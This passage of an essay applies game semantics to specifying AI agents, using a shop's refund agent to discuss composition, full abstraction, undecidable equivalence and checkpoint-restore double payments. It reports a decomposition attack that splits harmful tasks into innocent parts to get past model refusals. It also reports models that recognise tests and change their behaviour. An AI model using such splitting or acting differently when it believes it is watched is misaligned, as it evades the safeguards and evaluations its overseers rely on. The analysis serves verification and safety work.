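A strategy on A ⊸ B thus owes a win in B only if the supplier of A has kept its side of the bargain. With this definition, the composite of two winning strategies is winning, and in particular total. The proof that they cannot chatter for ever is short:

1. Suppose σ and τ are winning and their interaction stays in B for ever after some point. Then its A-part and its C-part are both finite.
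2. Since σ is winning and the A-part is finite, the B-part belongs to W_B.
3. Since τ is winning and the B-part belongs to W_B, the C-part belongs to W_C.
4. But W_C contains only infinite plays, and the C-part is finite, which is a contradiction.

The designer has to choose W_B, and this choice determines which agent is at fault for endless questioning. If it counts as a loss for the approval agent, the indecisive agent is not winning, so it fails its own check before anyone connects it to anything. If it counts as a win for the approval agent, the refund agent is at fault for getting into the exchange, and it would need a legal way to break off the questions, which the refund game doesn't provide. *Least and greatest fixpoints in game semantics* (2010) uses the same idea in models of logic, assigning a loser to every infinite play.

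A designer can also forbid endless exchanges directly. *Game Semantics for Martin-Löf Type Theory* (2016) cites a result that total strategies are closed under composition if they are also noetherian, a finiteness condition that excludes unbounded growth. An engineer might let the approval agent ask "amount?" at most three times. This limit fixes the indecisive agent, but a shop that wants an agent to serve customers indefinitely needs winning conditions, because it must allow some infinite plays.

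Concurrent agents can also get stuck waiting for each other. Suppose the refund agent won't state the amount until the refund is approved, and the approval agent won't approve it until it has the amount. Neither sends a message, so the customer's request stays open.

*Concurrent Games over Relational Structures* (2024) reports that winning strategies still compose in concurrent games without races. A race is a position where a move by one side rules out a move by the other, as when a customer can cancel a refund only until the agent pays it.

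Random behaviour causes a further problem, which matters for language models. Suppose the approval agent sometimes approves after hearing the sum and sometimes asks questions for ever. After hiding, the interactions that succeed leave `refund, pay(20), ok, done`, and those that go on for ever leave no completed outer play. The set of outer plays is therefore the same as for a reliable approval agent, so it shows that the customer may get the money but not that the customer may wait for ever.

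*The Mays and Musts of Concurrent Strategies* (Castellan, Clairambault and Winskel, 2021) studies this loss through tests. A strategy "may" pass a test if some run succeeds, and "must" pass it if every run succeeds. The paper first keeps the internal moves as neutral moves that belong to neither side. This preserves the information, but composition then has no identity. The second approach hides the internal moves and attaches to each strategy a record of the visible positions where it can stop. For the unreliable pair, this record includes the position just after "refund". The laws of composition hold again, and the model still distinguishes a refund that may arrive from one that must.

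### Safe parts and safe wholes

Game semantics is compositional, but two harmless agents can still form a harmful pair, and the semantics then computes the harmful behaviour. The claim that σ;τ is safe whenever σ and τ are both safe is much stronger. Recent papers on AI agents often use "compositional" for this stronger claim and argue that it is false.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal counterexample. One agent has capability u₁ and another has u₂. Neither can reach the forbidden capability f alone, but the two capabilities together yield it. In a shop, for example, one agent might be able to read stored card numbers and another to email strangers. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is old and that security researchers have studied it for decades. The new contributions are its application to agents and the finding that 42.6% of 900 recorded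 multi-tool runs contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such a step need not be dangerous, so the figure measures how common the structure is, not how often it causes harm.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about safety and collects experiments on it. In one, by Jones and colleagues, combined language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for isolated models. In another, by Kothamasu and colleagues, models refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of harmful tasks when given the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into innocent-looking parts and used a separate session for each, refusals fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%. In each session, the model followed its rules on the part it received, and the parts were harmful only when combined.

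The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the output of a group of language models can change dramatically with the order in which they deliberate. This is a serious practical problem, but it does not conflict with associativity, which does not imply that reordering is harmless. The paper concludes that evaluation should move from components to whole systems, which is sound advice where the component checks ignore what passes between the agents, as Spera's do.

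Component checks can do better if they include the shared interface. Winning strategies compose because both sides use the same W_B, which one has to achieve and the other may rely on. The shop can treat its payment rule in the same way:

- The refund agent pays n only after a yes, and n is the last sum it named before that yes.
- The approval agent says yes only after hearing a sum, and only if the last sum it heard is at most 50.

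In any full interaction, a payment of n then requires a yes to n, which requires n to be at most 50. The conclusion that no single payment exceeds 50 mentions only payments, so it still holds after hiding, and the shop can state it at the outer interface. The argument needs the rules of both components, and it must come before hiding because the yes connects the two rules.

Some properties carry over to the composite with less work. If all the refund agent's plays obey a rule about C-moves, such as never paying more than 100, then the composite obeys it with any approval agent. This is because every outer play is one of the refund agent's plays with the B-moves deleted, and the rule doesn't involve B-moves.

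The composite strategy also follows the legal order of moves at its outer interface. Abramsky and Jagadeesan treat the legal plays of a game as its safety specification, and in that sense joining two safe strategies does produce a safe one. But the refund game deliberately counts forbidden payments as legal moves, so for the shop this guarantees only the message format.

Composition also preserves determinism and limits on memory. If two strategies are both deterministic, both history-free or both innocent, so is their composite. For example, if two agents each remember only the current chain of calls, the system they form has the same limit.

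Loopholes also carry over to the joined strategy. The refund agent's rule still allows several payments on one approval, so the pair can approve once and pay 20 three times. Each payment passes both checks, but the customer receives 60 in total, even though the approval agent would have refused anything over 50.

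## What is full abstraction, and does an agent specification need it?

Requiring a replacement refund agent to have exactly the same strategy as the old one is often stricter than a shop needs. Suppose the agent must look up what the customer paid and whether the item is returnable before it asks for approval. The old agent checks the price first, and the replacement checks the returns policy first. Both always do both lookups and behave identically afterwards. Their strategies differ, but a customer can't tell which agent is handling the refund. A fully abstract model gives two programs the same meaning exactly when no surrounding program can tell them apart.

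### Contextual equivalence and full abstraction

The definitions come from work on PCF, the small functional language that the first game models described. A complete PCF program returns a number or a truth value, which anyone can observe. A context C[ ] is a program with a hole in it, and C[M] is the program that results from putting the term M in the hole. Curien, in *Definability and full abstraction*, defines contextual equivalence as follows:

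M ≃ N if and only if, for every context C and every value v, C[M] evaluates to v exactly when C[N] does.

Write ⟦M⟧ for the meaning of M in a model. The model is fully abstract if, for all terms M and N of the same type,

⟦M⟧ = ⟦N⟧ if and only if M ≃ N.

The left-to-right direction is soundness: terms with the same meaning are contextually equivalent. The converse is completeness.

Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness. In a compositional model, it follows from computational adequacy, which requires that a complete program evaluates to v exactly when its meaning is v. If ⟦M⟧ = ⟦N⟧, then C[M] and C[N] have the same meaning for every context C, so by adequacy they return the same value or both fail to return one. Completeness requires showing that whenever the model distinguishes two terms, some context does too.

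An unsound model could lead the shop to approve a replacement agent that behaves differently from the original, while an incomplete one could lead it to reject a replacement even though nobody would have noticed a difference.

### Parallel-or

In the 1970s the standard model of PCF was Dana Scott's. It orders the values of each type by how much information they carry, and adds a lowest element ⊥ for a computation that never finishes. Functions in the model must be continuous, which means that more information about the input never gives less about the output, and any finite piece of output depends on only a finite piece of input.

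One of these continuous functions is parallel-or, which satisfies three equations:

- por(true, ⊥) = true
- por(⊥, true) = true
- por(false, false) = false

A shop might want such a function if either of two managers can approve a large refund, since one yes should be enough even when the other manager never replies. An approval service can do this by asking both managers at once, but a PCF program can't, because it evaluates one thing at a time. Abramsky points out that PCF can define an "or" that evaluates its left argument first and another that evaluates its right argument first, but each hangs if the argument it starts with never finishes.

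Plotkin (1977) used parallel-or to show that Scott's model is not fully abstract for PCF. He defined two terms, M₀ and M₁, that each take a function f of two truth values and run three checks on it. Here Ω is a term that never finishes.

1. f(true, Ω) must return true.
2. f(Ω, true) must return true.
3. f(false, false) must return false.

If f passes all three, M₀ returns 0 and M₁ returns 1. If f fails any of them, both terms run forever. Parallel-or passes, so Scott's model gives M₀ and M₁ different meanings.

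No function that PCF can define passes all three checks. It either ignores both arguments or evaluates one of them first. If it ignores both, it returns the same result in checks 1 and 3, so it fails one of them. If it starts with the first argument, it hangs on check 2, and if it starts with the second, it hangs on check 1. Therefore M₀ and M₁ run forever whatever PCF function a context gives them, and they are contextually equivalent.

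Scott's model is thus sound for PCF but incomplete. Plotkin describes a practical consequence, an "unpleasant incompleteness phenomenon" in which a proof system based on the model may be unable to prove that M₀ and M₁ are equivalent, although this is fairly easy to see from how they run.

He also closed the gap by adding a parallel conditional to the language. This conditional can return a result before its condition is known if both branches agree. He proved that Scott's model is fully abstract for the extended PCF. Curien describes the general choice as varying the language to fit a model or the model to fit a language. An agent designer has less freedom. If the shop's approval service asks both managers at once, M₀ and M₁ are different programs for that shop, and it is correct for a model to distinguish them.

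### The search for a model without syntax

Most researchers wanted to keep PCF and change the model. Robin Milner showed in 1977 that PCF has essentially one fully abstract model in which the elements of function types are functions ordered pointwise. He constructed it from the terms of PCF, merging equivalent terms.

This construction met the definition but disappointed people. *The Undecidability of Contextual Equivalence on PCF2* (Brenner, 2024) quotes the logician Ralph Loader's complaint that such a construction doesn't show which mathematical structures suit the language and gives no useful techniques for reasoning about it. The full abstraction problem was to find a concrete model that does not refer to syntax. Nobody defined "concrete" precisely, so people could disagree about whether a given model was a solution.

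Abramsky and colleagues say that the earlier candidates failed because they contained "junk", elements that no PCF term denotes. In Scott's model, the junk consists of parallel functions. Gérard Berry and Pierre-Louis Curien's sequential algorithms exclude those functions but include algorithms that respond to how their arguments compute as well as to what they return. Junk matters because, as Milner had already shown, a model of his kind is fully abstract if and only if every compact (roughly, finite) element is the meaning of some term.

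### Definability and the quotient

The game models of 1993 solve the problem in two steps. The first is to show definability, which means that every compact strategy satisfying the conditions for PCF is the meaning of a term. Those conditions are bracketing and a limit on memory, such as innocence.

The proof constructs a term from the strategy's moves. For example, the strategy for λf. f(3) + 1 can be restricted to reply only when f returns a number below 10. Its first move asks for the output of f, so the term starts by calling f. When the environment asks for f's input, the strategy answers 3, so the argument is 3. If f returns 0, the strategy answers 1, if f returns 1, it answers 2, and so on until f returns 9, so the rest of the term is a table of ten cases. If one of those replies were another question, the same procedure would continue from there. The procedure ends because the strategy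 is finite.

Definability removes strategies that no program defines, but programs that behave the same in every context can still have different strategies. For example, a program can compute x + y by evaluating x first or y first. These are different strategies because the program's first move differs. No PCF context can distinguish them, since the sum needs both values and hangs if evaluating either one hangs.

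The second step merges such strategies by means of the **intrinsic preorder**. A test on a game A is a strategy α that uses A and then either reports success or never answers. For two strategies σ and τ on A,

σ ≲ τ if and only if every test that succeeds with σ also succeeds with τ.

If σ ≲ τ and τ ≲ σ, the quotient treats them as one element. A successful test uses only a finite part of α, and definability supplies a PCF term for that part, so the tests can tell two strategies apart exactly when PCF contexts can. The two ways of adding x and y become equal. Abramsky and colleagues also prove that the preorder is pointwise on function types, meaning one function is below another exactly when its result is below the other's for every argument, so the elements of the quotient behave like ordinary functions again.

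A higher place in this order doesn't make an agent safer. The strategy that never replies is at the bottom. A new refund agent above the old one passes every test the old one passed, but it may also pay refunds where the old one stayed silent.

Researchers disagree about how much the second step achieves. Curien calls full abstraction results obtained by such a quotient "somewhat cheap", because the construction uses nothing specific to games and works just as well on trees of PCF syntax. He sees definability as the main contribution of both 1993 models. Abramsky and colleagues agree that definability is the key step, but they also describe the quotient of their games as the first syntax-independent account of the fully abstract model. For a specification, definability probably matters more than the quotient. It guarantees that for each finite strategy in the model there is a program that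 carries it out, so a designer who specifies one knows it can be implemented.

### Loader's theorem

The definition of the quotient refers to every possible test but gives no procedure for finding out whether two strategies are equal. Loader proved in 2001 that no such procedure exists, even for finitary PCF, a version of the language whose only data are truth values and a term for an undefined result.

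As Brenner explains, the proof starts from string rewriting, the problem of deciding whether a given set of rules can turn one string into another. For example, the rule "replace e with f" turns aec into afc. Emil Post and Andrey Markov proved in the 1940s that no algorithm solves this problem in general. Loader encoded strings and rules as terms of finitary PCF, so that an algorithm for contextual equivalence would also solve string rewriting. Brenner breaks the argument into a chain of four reductions and checks the last three in the proof assistant Coq, but most of the difficulty is in the first.

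Loader's theorem is surprising because the fully abstract model of finitary PCF has only finitely many elements at each type. The game model has infinitely many strategies at each function type, and no algorithm can work out in general which of them to merge. Abramsky gives an argument, which he credits to Plotkin, that a model has to include some information about the process of computing, as strategies do. Suppose someone could define which functions are sequential, meaning the ones PCF can compute, using only the finite sets of functions at each type. Even if the definition used full higher-order logic, a computer could check it by exhaustive search, which would contradict Loader's theorem.

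The theorem also implies that no sound proof system can prove every true equivalence between terms of finitary PCF. If two terms differ, a computer can eventually find a context that separates them by trying contexts one after another. If a proof system could prove every true equivalence, the computer could search for a proof at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. That would decide equivalence, which the theorem shows is impossible.

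Checking one program can be easier than comparing two. *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (2024) notes that reachability, or whether a program can get to a given point, is decidable for finitary PCF, and that automatic verification tools rely on this. Checking the shop's payment rule resembles a reachability problem, since it means determining whether the agent can ever reach a forbidden payment.

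### Naming the contexts

Contextual equivalence depends on what the contexts can do, so a claim that two agents are equivalent is incomplete until it names a class of contexts. The agent that reads the price first and the one that reads the policy first show this. Their typical plays begin:

- refund, price?, 20, policy?, returnable, confirm, ...
- refund, policy?, returnable, price?, 20, confirm, ...

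A third agent reads the price twice, to be sure, and then the policy. Whether the environment can tell these agents apart depends on the database and on who can see its log:

| What the environment can do | Can it detect the order of the reads? | Can it detect a repeated read? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from fixed data, or fail to answer | No | No |
| Stop the request with an error that names the failed read | Yes | No |
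| Remember earlier reads | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the log | Yes | Yes |

With fixed data, all three agents get the same facts and treat the customer the same way. If both reads fail, one agent shows the customer an error about the price and another shows an error about the policy. A database with memory could mark an item as a final sale as soon as anyone reads its price. The agent that reads the price first would then refuse the refund, while the agent that reads the policy first would ask for approval. The database can detect a repeated read just by counting reads.

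The first three rows correspond to PCF, PCF with control and PCF with state. Curien reports that the innocent strategies used for PCF with control still need a quotient, because innocent contexts can't run all the tests that would separate them. Idealized Algol, which is roughly PCF with memory, needs no quotient. Two of its programs are equivalent exactly when they have the same complete plays, meaning well-bracketed plays in which every question has an answer. Customers and databases retain information, so this result suits agents much better than the one for PCF. It also suggests that the worst difficulties with the quotient come from contexts that have less memory than real environments.

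But complete plays leave out payments made during requests that never close. Suppose an agent responds to "refund" with pay(200), receives ok, and never closes the request. It has no complete play that starts with "refund", and neither does an agent that never replies. Under the rule for Idealized Algol the two are equivalent, even though one has paid out 200, because equivalence is defined only by the results of programs that finish. A designer therefore has to count the payment itself as an observation, whether or not the request closes.

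The choice of observations can greatly change the theory. In unary PCF, the only data type has a single value, so a context can observe only whether a program finishes. Curien notes that Loader proved equivalence decidable for this language, whereas it is undecidable for finitary PCF, which has two truth values. For language-model agents, the designer has to choose observations coarse enough for equivalence to be useful. If a context can inspect exact wording, two separately trained models will almost never be equivalent. In the refund game, the only observations are moves such as "confirm" and pay(20), so many differences in wording don't affect equivalence. Because these agents sample their replies, the definition of equivalence must compare the probabilities of each result instead of a single value.

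Plotkin's two terms also have a counterpart here, in two refund agents that first run his three checks on the approval service and go no further unless it passes. If it does, the first agent pays 20 and the second pays 200. As long as every service consults its managers one at a time, both agents hang and no environment distinguishes them. But if the shop installs a service that asks both managers at once, replacing the first agent with the second costs it 180. The pair is artificial, but relying on an equivalence outside the class of contexts for which it holds is a real mistake.

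### When a specification should ignore hidden differences

Full abstraction is most attractive when the shop specifies an agent by example. Suppose the shop has a reference agent that reads the price first, and tells a supplier to deliver one that behaves the same. If "the same" means having the same strategy, the supplier is not allowed to reverse the two reads, or to keep the price in memory to avoid a second read, even though these changes could make the agent faster without affecting any customer. The shop meant to require equivalence for the customer, which permits both changes, and a fully abstract model would express exactly that requirement.

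A specification also contains general statements, such as "for every approval service, the agent pays at most 50". In a model with junk, "every" also ranges over services that no program could implement, so an agent might fail the specification because of a service that can't exist. In *Logical Full Abstraction and PCF*, Longley and Plotkin study a stronger property. A model has logical full abstraction if logical formulas, including those with quantifiers, are true in the model exactly when they are true of programs. Ordinary full abstraction doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only equations. For standard interpretations, they prove that logical full abstraction is equivalent to ordinary full abstraction together with universality, which means that every computable element of the model is the meaning of a program.

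A serious objection is that the shop may care about differences its customers can't see. Suppose its privacy rule lets an agent look up what a customer paid only after the policy shows that the item is returnable. The agent that reads the policy first can comply by skipping the price if the item was a final sale, but the agent that always reads the price first breaks the rule. If the database answers from fixed data, customers see the same behaviour from both. A model that is fully abstract for those customers gives both agents the same meaning, so it can't express the privacy rule, just as an outer strategy can't express a rule about hidden moves.

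Adding an observer who reads the log solves this problem. The two agents are then no longer equivalent, and a model that is fully abstract for the larger class of observers has to keep the order of reads. But the supplier can no longer reorder them. The shop can't have both in a single model, because the specification has to include any detail that a rule depends on.

Some differences between agents don't appear in any log of moves. An agent might copy a customer's card number into its own memory. If it would use the number in some environment, a context in the class that recreates that environment reveals the copy. If it would never use the number in any environment, it has the same strategy as an agent that kept nothing. The shop may still want to forbid the copy, because someone could steal it from the machine. To do so, the shop would have to inspect the implementation or add moves for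 reading and writing memory to the game.

An agent specification therefore needs soundness for a class of contexts that includes every observer whose view matters. Completeness helps when the shop compares a new agent with a reference agent, because it prevents pointless rejections. The shop doesn't need completeness for the payment rule, because it can check the rule directly on the plays of a strategy, and it does no harm if the model records more than the customer sees.

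### Tests and all contexts

A shop would probably compare two agents by running both through a set of test conversations. Each test is a context, so a failed test can prove that the agents are not equivalent. Passing every test proves only that those contexts don't separate them, whereas contextual equivalence requires that no context in the class does.

No finite set of tests can show that the refund agent follows the payment rule. Suppose no test conversation contains more than k questions about the amount. An agent could behave correctly until a customer has asked "amount?" k + 1 times, and then pay 200 after the yes. It would pass every test but break the rule. Adding a test with k + 1 questions would catch this agent, but not one that waits for k + 2.

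Finitary PCF shows that finiteness alone wouldn't solve the problem. Each type has only finitely many elements in the fully abstract model, so choosing a context to separate each pair gives a finite set of tests that detects every difference. But no algorithm can produce such a set from the type, because we could then decide whether two terms are equivalent by running them through the tests, which Loader's theorem rules out.

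Tests give even less assurance if the agent can recognise them. The refund agent above happens to behave well in short conversations, but a capable model might notice signs of a test and behave differently when they are absent. Monitoring the agent during use could catch some of what the tests miss. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-deployment testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

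The tests would be informative if the agent had high evaluation invariance, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines as the extent to which a model behaves consistently whether or not it believes someone is evaluating it. Unlike contextual equivalence, which compares two agents in the same context, evaluation invariance compares one agent across contexts that do and don't look like tests. In the AI company Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to indicate that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, a shop can't tell how far good test results carry over to its customers.

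## What if the environment breaks the rules of the game?

In the classic game models, the contexts that decide whether two programs are equivalent are programs in the same language. The refund agent's environment includes customers, a payment service and the machine that runs the agent. It is not written in any one language, and it can do things that no context in the model does.

In the classic models, the rules bind both sides. Castellan and colleagues point out that each model's definition of a play determines how much the environment can observe. In Hyland and Ong's games, for example, Opponent also obeys bracketing and visibility, so it never answers a question twice.

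An environment that can run code in the background can tell apart some programs that a sequential one can't. *Concurrent Visibility* gives an example of two programs that both create a memory cell x containing true, and give an unknown function f a way to set x to false. After f returns, the first program returns false and the second returns "x and not x", which requires reading x twice. If f has stopped running by then, x can't change between the reads, so the second program also returns false. But if f has left a thread running in the background, the thread can set x to false between the reads, in which case the second program reads true, then false, and returns true.

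Ghica's lecture notes list several ordinary ways for a program to interact with code from outside its language, including separately compiled modules, libraries in other languages and calls to the operating system. One response is to drop most of the rules for both the program and its environment. In *The far side of the cube*, Ghica (2019) removes alternation, bracketing and innocence, and keeps little more than the requirement that an earlier move justifies each later one. Every strategy in the resulting model is still the meaning of some program in a language with memory, semaphores and threads that can outlive the call that started them. The environment is therefore still a program, though in a richer language.

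### An Opponent limited only by what it knows

In *A System-Level Game Semantics*, Ghica and Tzevelekos (2012) drop the rules for Opponent but not for Player, which remains a program in a small C-like language. Opponent is "omnipotent" in that it can make any available move in any order, even if no program in the language could. But it can't use a name it hasn't learned, so it is not omniscient. This resembles the Dolev–Yao model in security research, where an attacker controls every message on a network but can't break the encryption.

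A name can stand for a memory location, a function or a continuation, which is the point where a suspended call will resume. When Opponent is in control, the state is written ⟨⟨N | P ⊢ s⟩⟩. N is the set of names in use, P is the subset that is public, and s is the store, which holds the contents of memory and the suspended calls. At the start, P contains only the names that the program imports or exports. Control then passes between the two sides in four ways:

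- **The program calls out.** It calls a function f that it doesn't define, with an argument v. It saves its unfinished work under a fresh continuation name and makes that name public.
- **Opponent returns.** It picks any public continuation of the program and returns a value to it. It may also overwrite any public memory location. The value and the new contents may include only public or fresh names.
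- **Opponent calls in.** It calls any function of the program whose name is public, under the same limits.
- **The program returns.** It hands a value back to Opponent.

Whenever the program calls out or returns, the names in v become public, along with every name that Opponent can reach from a public one by following pointers in memory. The new public set is Cl(s, P ∪ ν(v)), where ν(v) is the set of names in v and Cl adds the reachable ones. A call also adds the new continuation name.

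Calling Opponent "omnipotent" slightly exaggerates its power. It can act only when it has control, so it can't change memory while the program is computing. This model therefore doesn't cover the background thread in the earlier example.

### Composition and equivalence

Two modules M and M′ can be joined in two ways. An engineer can link their code, written M · M′, or join their meanings with an operation ⊗ that turns the calls and returns between them into silent steps. Ghica and Tzevelekos prove that the results agree:

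⟦M · M′⟧ ∼ ⟦M⟧ ⊗ ⟦M′⟧

Here ∼ is a form of bisimulation that ignores silent steps. Each side can match every visible move of the other, and the resulting states are again related. Ghica describes the theorem as a "no cheating" condition, because the program has to disclose enough for the modules to work together. If a program did not disclose its continuation names, for instance, its calls could not return.

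Ghica and Tzevelekos compare modules using a simpler bisimulation that also ignores the choice of private names. They prove that bisimilarity is a congruence, meaning that if M₁ and M₂ are bisimilar, then so are M₁ · M and M₂ · M for every module M. Bisimilar modules can therefore replace each other, just as identical strategies can. Bisimilarity is finer than contextual equivalence in the language, because this Opponent can distinguish some modules that no program in the language can distinguish.

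### One question, two answers

The main example in the paper is a small program called prot. It creates a secret and a key, both of them fresh names, and calls a function "read" to get an input from the environment. If the input equals the key, prot returns the secret. Otherwise it returns the key. The secret seems safe, because the environment doesn't learn the key until prot has finished. But this play is possible:

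| Step | Side | Move | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment | calls prot | none |
| 2 | Program | calls read | 1 |
| 3 | Environment | returns an arbitrary name from read | 2 |
| 4 | Program | returns the key | 1 |
| 5 | Environment | returns the key from read | 2 |
| 6 | Program | returns the secret | 1 |

At step 5 the environment gives a second answer to the same call to "read". The rules allow this because the continuation became public at step 2 and nothing removes it after use. No program in the language can make this move, since the language has no command for resuming an old call. So no context written in the language can distinguish prot from a simpler program that ignores its input and always returns the key, but the six-step play distinguishes them.

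The second answer is also possible on a real computer. Someone can run prot in a virtual machine, pause it at the call to "read", and copy the machine's saved state. One copy receives an arbitrary input and returns the key. The other copy then receives that key and returns the secret. Both the program and its "read" function can be ordinary code, because the copying happens outside them. Scrambling the program's instructions or memory addresses doesn't prevent this, as Ghica notes, because whoever copies the state doesn't need to understand it.

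prot could record that "read" has returned and refuse a second answer. This defence works in the formal model, where the store keeps the record between steps 3 and 5. It fails against the virtual machine, because the second copy dates from before the first answer and doesn't contain the record. The original rules have no move that duplicates the whole state, and Ghica's notes suggest adding one.

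### What an omnipotent environment still cannot do

Some equivalences survive even against this Opponent. Ghica and Tzevelekos give three modules that export a function f and import an unknown function g:

- f creates a local variable x with the value 0, calls g, and returns the value of x;
- x belongs to the whole module instead of to f, and f again calls g and returns the value of x;
- there is no x, and f calls g and returns 0.

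All three are bisimilar. Since g never receives the name of x, it can't change x's value, whatever else it does. Ghica's notes add a pair of counters that run through 0, 1 and 2. One counts up, while the other counts down and reverses the sign when it returns its value. The environment can't distinguish them because it has no access to the stored number.

These results depend on private names staying private. Ordinary C compilers don't ensure this, because they place variables at predictable addresses where g could find them. If every name were public, Opponent could break any equivalence. Ghica and Tzevelekos therefore treat their semantics as a specification for a tamper-proof compiler, which might hide variables by randomising the memory layout.

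Special hardware can enforce a similar limit. In a capability machine, code can use a region of memory only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) proves a "universal contract" for such a machine, under which, roughly, arbitrary unknown code can't exceed the authority of the tokens it has. In one example, a client hands a computation to untrusted code, which passes it on to a protected component. The client can verify that the answer came from the right component, and the proof holds whatever the untrusted code does in between. *Cerisier* uses program logic instead of games, but it also limits the environment by what the environment has, without predicting its behavior.

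A language-model agent protects secrets less reliably than these programs do. They disclose a name only when their code passes it out, whereas a customer may be able to persuade an agent to reveal anything in its transcript. Keeping secret names in the conventional code around the model would be safer.

### Agents that can be copied

Nobody has applied system-level semantics to AI agents, so what follows is inference. Pausing and copying are unusual for most programs but standard in agent software. Many frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can wait for human approval, recover from a crash or try a different approach.

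Suppose a framework saves the refund agent's state just after the customer says yes. The agent pays 20, the payment service replies ok, and the machine crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint, and the agent pays again:

`refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes, pay(20), ok, pay(20), ok, done`

The customer receives 40 for a single approval, even though the agent followed a correct strategy both times. Each time, its own history ended with the yes, and the right reply to that history is pay(20). The agent would therefore satisfy a specification that covers only the strategy and assumes that it runs once from each point. The shop has to check the plays of the agent and its framework together, with "restore" as a possible move of the environment.

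Tests of existing software suggest that this matters in practice. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks and checked, among other properties, whether a run paused for approval accepts only one answer. This held when answers came one after another but failed when several processes resumed the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process triggered the action that the approval was supposed to guard. Khan also distinguishes accepting an approval twice from acting on it twice. A system that reuses the stored result of the first payment might accept the same approval twice but pay only once, which would leave the approval record wrong even though the amount paid was right.

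The record of used approvals must be kept where a restore can't reach it, for the same reason that prot couldn't protect itself with a note in its own memory. Khan's repair puts the record in a store that all the processes share. When several processes compete to resume the same run, the repaired system lets one proceed and refuses the rest before any step runs.

Fresh names offer another way to do this in the refund game. Suppose the customer answers yes(n), where n is a new name, and the agent orders the payment with pay(20, n). A copy made after the yes has the same n, so the payment service can reject the second order. This wouldn't work if the agent invented the name when it paid, because each copy could invent a different one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that restored agents tend to write slightly different requests, which servers treat as new. They also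 report that none of the 12 frameworks they surveyed ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

The links between copies matter as much as the list of calls. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval, authorises payment to one supplier, and then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier. It may then ask for the same approval again or pay both suppliers. The paper proves that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite verdicts, depending on which call refers to which action. Justification pointers have a similar role, but a pointer within one play doesn't show that two calls are copies of each other. The shop's log would need an extra field for that.

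Copying also weakens guarantees about agents that sample their replies. A deterministic agent gives the same reply each time someone restores it to the same point, but an agent that samples may give a different one. If a language-model agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying without approval, someone who restores it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one unapproved payment, assuming the attempts are independent.

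Not every agent needs to be defended against an omnipotent Opponent. The shop usually controls the machine, and if it can reliably prevent copying, it can go back to assuming one answer per question. The model is also pessimistic because it treats the whole environment as one side. Once the agent has told the customer a name, the model treats the payment service as having it too, so the service could answer "confirm" in the customer's place. Separating the two requires levels of trust. The event structures used for parallel programs are more flexible because, as Castellan and colleagues point out, a designer can use them to compute the plays for whichever kind of environment seems realistic. However, they make the model more detailed and probably further from full abstraction.

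### Effects that nobody modelled

Even an omnipotent Opponent can only make moves that exist in the game. Abramsky's definition of a game starts with a given set of moves, and Ghica and Tzevelekos limit the moves to calls and returns, together with the visible part of memory. The semantics excludes low-level attacks, such as buffer overflows, by assumption. A proof about all plays therefore doesn't cover effects that no move represents.

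Suppose the refund agent includes the customer's card number in the text of its request for approval. If the game records only "confirm", this play is identical to a harmless one. A model can also leave out things the environment can do. If "read" returns only once in the model, we can correctly prove that prot keeps its secret, but the proof doesn't apply to a machine that someone can copy.

Fresh names solve part of this problem. They let the game include customers, orders and tools that didn't exist when the shop wrote the specification. If the environment gives the agent a new function during a conversation, the game can record the agent's call and its argument. A rule could then forbid calls to functions that the shop didn't supply. But a fresh name can only add a new object of a known kind, not a new kind of effect, such as the agent slowing down the shop's website by sending too many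 requests.

The game can cover more of what the agent does if its moves are coarser. Instead of "confirm" and pay(20), it could have a single move send(c, m), in which the agent sends message m over channel c. The card number then appears in the play, along with anything else the agent sends. The shop can make the list of channels complete by running the agent in a sandbox that blocks all others. The exact checker for the laptop purchase depends on a similar condition, since Zheng and colleagues require every tool call to pass through a trusted runtime. No theorem about the game can show whether the sandbox blocks every other channel, because that depends on how the sandbox is engineered.

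The drawback of coarse moves is that they record an action without identifying what kind of action it is. Suppose the agent emails an employee asking them to pay Ben 200 by hand. The play contains the email but no payment order, so a rule about pay(n) doesn't apply. The shop could forbid all email, but that may make the agent useless. It could instead decide which messages count as payment orders, but that requires a reliable way to label real events.

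## How can a game say what an agent may and must do?

A strategy fixes the agent's reply to everything the environment can do, which is more than the shop wants to specify. The shop may accept either a refund or a refusal from its agent, as long as any refund is for the sum the customer approved. It therefore needs to describe a range of acceptable strategies. The description has to separate the agent's choices from the customer's, because the agent may choose among its own options but must handle whatever the customer chooses.

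### Why a set of plays is too coarse

Koenig and Shao (2020), in *Refinement-Based Game Semantics for Certified Abstraction Layers*, show the difficulty with a program that doubles the number in a memory cell. The environment starts the program, the program asks to read the cell, the environment supplies the number n, and the program writes 2n back:

`run, read, n, write(2n), ok, done`

For every n, the program's strategy contains this play and its even-length prefixes. In the usual model, one strategy refines another if it contains all of the other's plays. A strategy can then serve as a specification, which an implementation meets if it contains all of the specification's plays.

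This works while each n has only one correct result. Now suppose the program may write any value within 1 of 2n, so that for n = 5 it may write 9, 10 or 11. The union of the three strategies contains all three writes, so an implementation would have to contain all three as well, and a program that always writes 10 would fail. The intersection looks more promising, because a specification that accepts any of three programs can demand only what all three deliver. But the three plays part ways at the write, so almost nothing is left:

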